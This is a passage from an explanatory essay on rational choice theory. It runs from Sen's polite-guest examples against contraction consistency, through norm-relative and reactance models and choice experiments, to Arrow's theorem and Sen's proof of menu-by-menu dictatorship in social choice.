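The consistency conditions allow an economist who has seen some of a person's choices to predict others. Sen's examples cast doubt on the conditions but don't replace them, and a theory that allows every choice function predicts nothing. Sen granted that there are still practical reasons to use the conditions. An economist who studies how shoppers choose between brands of soap can reasonably assume that nobody minds taking the last bar, but she bases this on what she knows about shoppers, not on a requirement of consistency.

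### A ranking that varies with the menu

People can maximize without satisfying contraction consistency. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), a sequel to the 1993 paper, Sen let the chooser's ranking vary with the menu. The polite guest ranks taking nothing above taking the last apple, but when two apples are left she ranks either one above taking nothing. She takes her top-ranked option both times, and breaks contraction consistency only because her ranking changes.

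Sen also required less of a maximizer than the theory of binary choice does. A best option is at least as good as every other option on the menu, while an option is maximal if no other option on the menu is better. Someone choosing between two careers she cannot compare has no best option, but both careers are maximal, so she maximizes whichever she takes.

If the ranking may change with the menu in any way, the theory rules out no choices, just as when every option's description included its menu. To make predictions, theorists must limit how the ranking can change. Bossert and Suzumura quote one suggestion from Sen's 1997 paper, that the chooser first reduces the menu to a "permissible" subset and then maximizes a single ranking over that subset.

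### Never choosing the uniquely largest

In 1996 the economists Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner replied to Sen with a theory of one choice rule. The chooser has a fixed, transitive ranking. If a single option ranks above all the others, she leaves it and takes the best of the rest. If several options tie for the top, she accepts any of them.

This theory describes the guest who never takes the largest slice of cake, and it makes testable predictions because her choices from pairs reveal her ranking. If she takes the 60-gram slice from {60, 80}, the 80-gram slice must rank higher, since she always leaves the top one. Suppose she also takes 60 from {60, 100} and 80 from {80, 100}. The theory then implies that she will take 80 from {60, 80, 100}, and either of the other choices would refute it. As in the standard theory, her choices from pairs determine her choices from larger menus, but she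 takes the second-ranked slice instead of the top one.

The rule applies to few other situations. Bossert and Suzumura consider a basket with one apple and one orange, and a guest who prefers apples. Under the rule, she must take the orange, but this is not obviously polite, because everyone else at the table might prefer oranges. The theory also excludes menus with only one item, since the rule would leave her nothing to choose.

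Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu later developed similar theories for other habits, such as taking the middle option. In another of their theories, a person may protest by refusing to choose, for example when the government has banned every newspaper but its own. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that each of these theories covers only the behaviour it was designed for.

### Removing what a norm forbids

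Bossert and Suzumura's own method applies to any norm that forbids particular choices. They represent a norm as a list of pairs (S, w), where each pair means that the chooser may not take w from the menu S. The norm must permit at least one option from every menu. Her choices are rational relative to the norm if there is a single relation R such that, from every menu, she accepts exactly the permitted options that are at least as good under R as every other permitted option.

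In the apple example, the norm contains one pair, which forbids taking the apple y from {x, y} and leaves taking nothing (x) as the only permitted option. When the menu also includes a second apple, z, the norm forbids nothing. A single relation that ranks both apples above taking nothing therefore fits both of the guest's choices.

Bossert and Suzumura adapt revealed preference to test whether such a relation exists. A choice reveals that x is at least as good as y only if the chooser accepts x from a menu where the norm also permits y, so when the guest leaves the last apple, her choice reveals nothing about how much she likes apples. She passes the test if she accepts every permitted option that her choices reveal to be at least as good as all the permitted options on the menu. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a suitable relation exists if and only if she passes. They also give a stricter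 test for whether the relation can be a complete, transitive ranking. If the norm forbids nothing, both tests reduce to those of the ordinary theory.

A guest who follows a norm of politeness can still choose inconsistently. Suppose the norm forbids nothing except taking the last apple. From a basket of two apples and two pears, she would accept an apple but not a pear. After the host adds a third apple, she would accept only a pear. The norm permits her to take any fruit from either basket, so it doesn't justify the change. Her choice from the larger basket reveals that pears are at least as good as apples, so she should also have been willing to accept a pear from the smaller one.

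The test is useful only if the theorist knows the norm independently of the choices. If she could invent a norm after seeing the choices, she could say that it forbade every option the person rejected, and everyone would pass.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that the method assumes people never break the norm. They describe a man who is extraordinarily fond of mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years. At a party he might take the last mango, although he would leave the last pear. He accepts the norm against taking the last fruit of its kind but gives it only limited weight. Bossert and Suzumura's definition doesn't allow him to take a forbidden option, so they can describe him only by saying that the norm doesn't cover mangoes.

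Treating "the last mango" and "one of several mangoes" as different options avoids this problem. The man can rank the last mango above taking nothing and the last pear below taking nothing, so his respect for the norm affects his ranking without always deciding what he does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that some considerations don't naturally forbid anything. Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator, for example, weighs the two parties' disappointments, and no settlement is forbidden to him.

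### When restrictions make an option more attractive

In 1972 Miami-Dade County banned phosphate detergent. Some consumers who had not previously preferred it began buying it in neighbouring counties and smuggling it home. Boissonnet and Ghersengorin's *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit* (2025) uses this case to introduce a theory of people who react against restrictions. Let x be phosphate detergent from a neighbouring county, y the same detergent from a shop in Miami, and z a phosphate-free brand. A consumer chooses z when all three are available but x once y is banned, which violates contraction consistency.

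In their model, the consumer sorts options into types and chooses in two steps. She first keeps the best available option of each type, using a ranking that reflects ordinary satisfaction. She then chooses among these using a second ranking, which also reflects her reaction to restrictions. The two phosphate detergents, x and y, belong to one type, and she prefers y because she can buy it locally. Her second ranking puts x above z and z above y. When all three are available, she keeps y and z and chooses z. After the ban, y is unavailable, so she keeps x and z and chooses x.

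Boissonnet and Ghersengorin prove that a person who always picks exactly one option fits this model if and only if she satisfies expansion consistency and two further conditions. One excludes cycles among similar options. The other requires her reaction to be stable, so that if she chooses x over z and z over y, she must also choose x over any phosphate-free brand that she would reject in favour of y.

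The polite guest does not fit the model, because she breaks expansion consistency. The choices of the person who fasts do fit, if we treat eating well and eating a little as one type and not eating as another. But Sen's explanation is that he eats a little because going without food is no longer a fast, whereas in the model he does so because losing the good meal makes eating more attractive. His choices satisfy the same conditions under either explanation. Boissonnet and Ghersengorin acknowledge that such reversals have competing interpretations.

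### A menu's most generous option

Hashidate and Yoshihara's *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2026, revised November) examines regularity for people who choose each option with some probability. Regularity is the condition that adding an option must not make any existing option more likely to be chosen. It is the probabilistic counterpart of contraction consistency.

They consider a largely selfish person who divides 10 dollars between himself and someone else. He feels some pressure to be generous, and randomizing makes it easier for him to avoid committing himself to the selfish option. In the model, the menu affects this pressure only through its most generous option, which Hashidate and Yoshihara call the normative ceiling. A higher ceiling makes his probabilities respond less to money. Options that were likely become less likely, and some that were unlikely can become more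 likely. They calculate the following probabilities for one version of the model:

| Option | When he can't give everything away | When he can |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 10 dollars | 0.715 | 0.483 |
| Split equally | 0.285 | 0.322 |
| Give all 10 dollars away | not available | 0.195 |

Making it possible to give everything away raises the chance of an equal split, which violates regularity. The model allows such an increase only when the new option raises the maximum amount that can be given, and only for the less selfish of the existing options. If giving everything away is already possible, adding the equal split must make each of the other options less likely.

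Hashidate and Yoshihara take these menus from an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu (2025), in which 42 per cent of 104 participants violated regularity. A theory that required violations, or excluded them, would be wrong about many of these people. The model allows people to satisfy or violate regularity, but specifies where violations can occur.

### What happens when people choose again

Some violations of contraction consistency are probably mistakes. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, tested whether people become more consistent when they face the same menus repeatedly. They asked 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn to choose between lotteries, each with three possible money prizes. Seven lotteries made up 15 menus: nine with two lotteries, four with three and two with four. Each participant saw every menu five times, without feedback, and so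 made 75 decisions. At the end, the experimenters drew one decision at random and played the chosen lottery for real money.

The share of participants who violated contraction consistency at least once fell from 62 per cent in their first 15 decisions to 33 per cent in their last 15, which used the same menus in the same order. Median decision times also fell, from about 16 seconds to about 6. The participants had learned nothing new about the lotteries, so the improvement suggests that many early violations were errors that practice helped to remove.

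The remaining violations do not confirm Sen's argument, and their decline does not count against it, because the participants had no obvious reason to let the other lotteries affect how they compared two of them. No rule of politeness applies to lottery tickets as it does to the last apple. The odds were printed on each ticket, so the other options gave no further information about it. Declining a ticket is also unlike fasting, which depends on having food available to refuse. Sen's polite guest does have a reason to consider the other options, so she need not change her behaviour however often she sees the fruit basket.

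Participants could also postpone a decision, which cost them half a pound or half a euro if the experimenters later drew that decision for payment. So in some of the recorded violations, a person may have accepted a lottery from a large menu but postponed choosing from a smaller one. In every round, 15 or 16 per cent of participants postponed at least one decision. Dohmen and Gerasimou connect this with a distinction in Sen's 1997 paper between being unable to rank two options yet and holding that they cannot be ranked at all, however long one thinks about them. The steady rate of postponement fits the second possibility, although Dohmen and Gerasimou note that some people may have wanted to avoid the effort of comparing complicated odds.

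### Arrow's theorem and Buchanan's objection

The consistency conditions have also played a large part in the theory of collective decisions. Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture, credits Kenneth Arrow with giving this theory its modern form. Arrow asked how a society could turn its members' rankings of the options into a single social ranking. He required the social ranking to be complete and transitive whatever rankings the members had, and imposed two further conditions:

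- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank x and y.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, only a dictatorship satisfies all these requirements. In a dictatorship, one person's strict preferences always become society's, whatever anyone else prefers.

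Majority voting can satisfy Arrow's other conditions without producing a transitive ranking. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so the majority's choices from pairs form the same cycle as Karl's did in the first section.

James Buchanan, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1986, objected to the demand for such a ranking. A person may need coherent preferences, but Buchanan saw no reason why the results of voting should look like one person's choices, since society is not a person. The New York Review of Books describes him as a fierce critic of the idea of combining individual preferences into a "social choice". If he is right, a cycle of majorities need not be a defect, and Arrow's theorem depends on a requirement we can reject.

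One response is to drop the social ranking and ask only which options society chooses from each menu, given its members' preferences. Sakamoto and Tadenuma (2024), in *Independent Decisiveness, Dictatorship, and Inter-menu Consistency*, explain that this alone removes the impossibility if we adapt independence in the usual way, by requiring the choice from a menu to depend only on people's preferences among the options on that menu. The Borda count satisfies this requirement if we count points separately for each menu. On a menu of three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last.

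| | First set of preferences | Second set of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Three voters | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| Two voters | b, c, a | b, a, c |
| Points | a 6, **b 7**, c 2 | **a 8**, b 4, c 3 |

With the first set of preferences, society chooses b from {a, b, c}. Without c, a beats b by three points to two, so the Borda count breaks contraction consistency in the same way as Sen's three choosers. Theorists including Blair and colleagues (1976) recovered results like Arrow's by requiring some consistency between menus, but Buchanan could reject those requirements too.

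### Sen's extension

The main formal result of the 1993 paper does without any such requirement. Instead, Sen uses a different independence condition and derives a dictator from people's preferences and society's choices on a single menu. As Sakamoto and Tadenuma state the theorem, it has three conditions:

- **Non-emptiness:** society always chooses something from the menu.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y and both are on the menu, society does not choose y.
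- **Independent decisiveness:** suppose that whenever all members of a group prefer x to y, and however everyone else ranks those two, there are some preferences over the other options that would lead society to choose x and reject y. Society must then reject y whenever all members of the group prefer x to y, whatever anyone thinks of the other options.

The Borda count fails the third condition. The three voters in the table prefer a to b. If they put c between a and b, and the other two voters put c last, a wins no matter how the other two rank a and b. Independent decisiveness therefore requires society to reject b whenever those three prefer a to b, but society chooses b with the first set of preferences.

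The three conditions imply that, on a menu with at least three options, one person can always exclude any option by preferring another option on the menu to it. Sakamoto and Tadenuma report that Sen proves this by adapting two lemmas from the proof of Arrow's theorem. In these lemmas, a group is decisive for x against y if society never chooses y when all members of the group prefer x to y.

The first lemma extends a group's power from one pair of options to every pair on the menu. Suppose a group is decisive for x against y, and let z be a third option. Let the group's members rank x first, y second and z third. Let everyone else put y above both x and z, which they can rank in any order, and let everyone put the remaining options at the bottom. Society rejects y because the group is decisive for x against y. It rejects z because everyone prefers y to z, and it rejects the remaining options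 because everyone prefers x to them. Only x is left, so by non-emptiness society chooses x. This works however the others rank x and z, so independent decisiveness makes the group decisive for x against z. Similar steps cover the other pairs.

In the corresponding step of Arrow's proof, society ranks x above y and y above z, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. Sen's version of the step doesn't need a transitive ranking, because excluding every other option leaves only x.

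The second lemma shows that a decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Divide the original group into two parts, H and K, and suppose that everyone in H prefers x to z. If society can choose x and reject z however everyone outside H ranks them, independent decisiveness makes H decisive for x against z. Otherwise, the people outside H can rank x and z in some way under which society never chooses x while rejecting z. Fix those rankings. Let everyone in the original group prefer x to y, let everyone in K prefer z to y, and put the remaining options at the bottom. Society rejects y because the original group is decisive, so it must choose z, alone or with x. Since this holds however people outside K rank z and y, K is decisive for z against y.

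Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive. We then apply the second lemma repeatedly, using the first to extend each smaller group's power, until we reach a decisive group of one person. The argument needs a third option, so it fails on a menu of two, where simple majority voting satisfies all the conditions.

### A dictator for each menu

The person who decides can differ from menu to menu. Sakamoto and Tadenuma therefore distinguish a local dictator, who has this power over one menu, from a global dictator, who has it over all menus. They doubt that local dictatorship is always objectionable. A society could let its best health expert choose among health policies and its best transport expert choose among transport policies. If every citizen decided some questions, power might be divided equally.

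Sen's conclusion is therefore weaker than Arrow's, but still serious. If one person decided an election among three candidates, the other voters would hardly be reassured to learn that a different person would decide if a fourth were standing. Sen reaches this result without assuming that society's choices from different menus must be consistent with one another, so Buchanan cannot avoid it by rejecting that assumption.

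To obtain a single dictator for every menu, we have to restore a condition that links choices from different menus. Suppose Ann is the dictator when all options are available and Ben is the dictator on a smaller menu that contains x and y. If Ann ranks x first and everyone else ranks y first, with no ties, society chooses x from the full menu but y from the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency. Sakamoto and Tadenuma use this argument, with a version of the condition that allows for ties, to prove that Ann and Ben must be the same person.

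None of Sen's three conditions links choices from different menus, so none is an internal correspondence in his sense. The theorem also allows people to rank the options differently on different menus, since each application uses only their rankings from one menu. A voter who disliked taking the last apple could therefore have a different ranking for each basket.

But independent decisiveness does link society's choices from the same menu when its members' preferences change, and this requirement also needs a defence. Someone who favours the Borda count could argue that c's position matters because a voter who ranks c between a and b may prefer a to b more strongly than one who ranks a and b next to each other. A defender of the condition would then have to explain why society should ignore such evidence.
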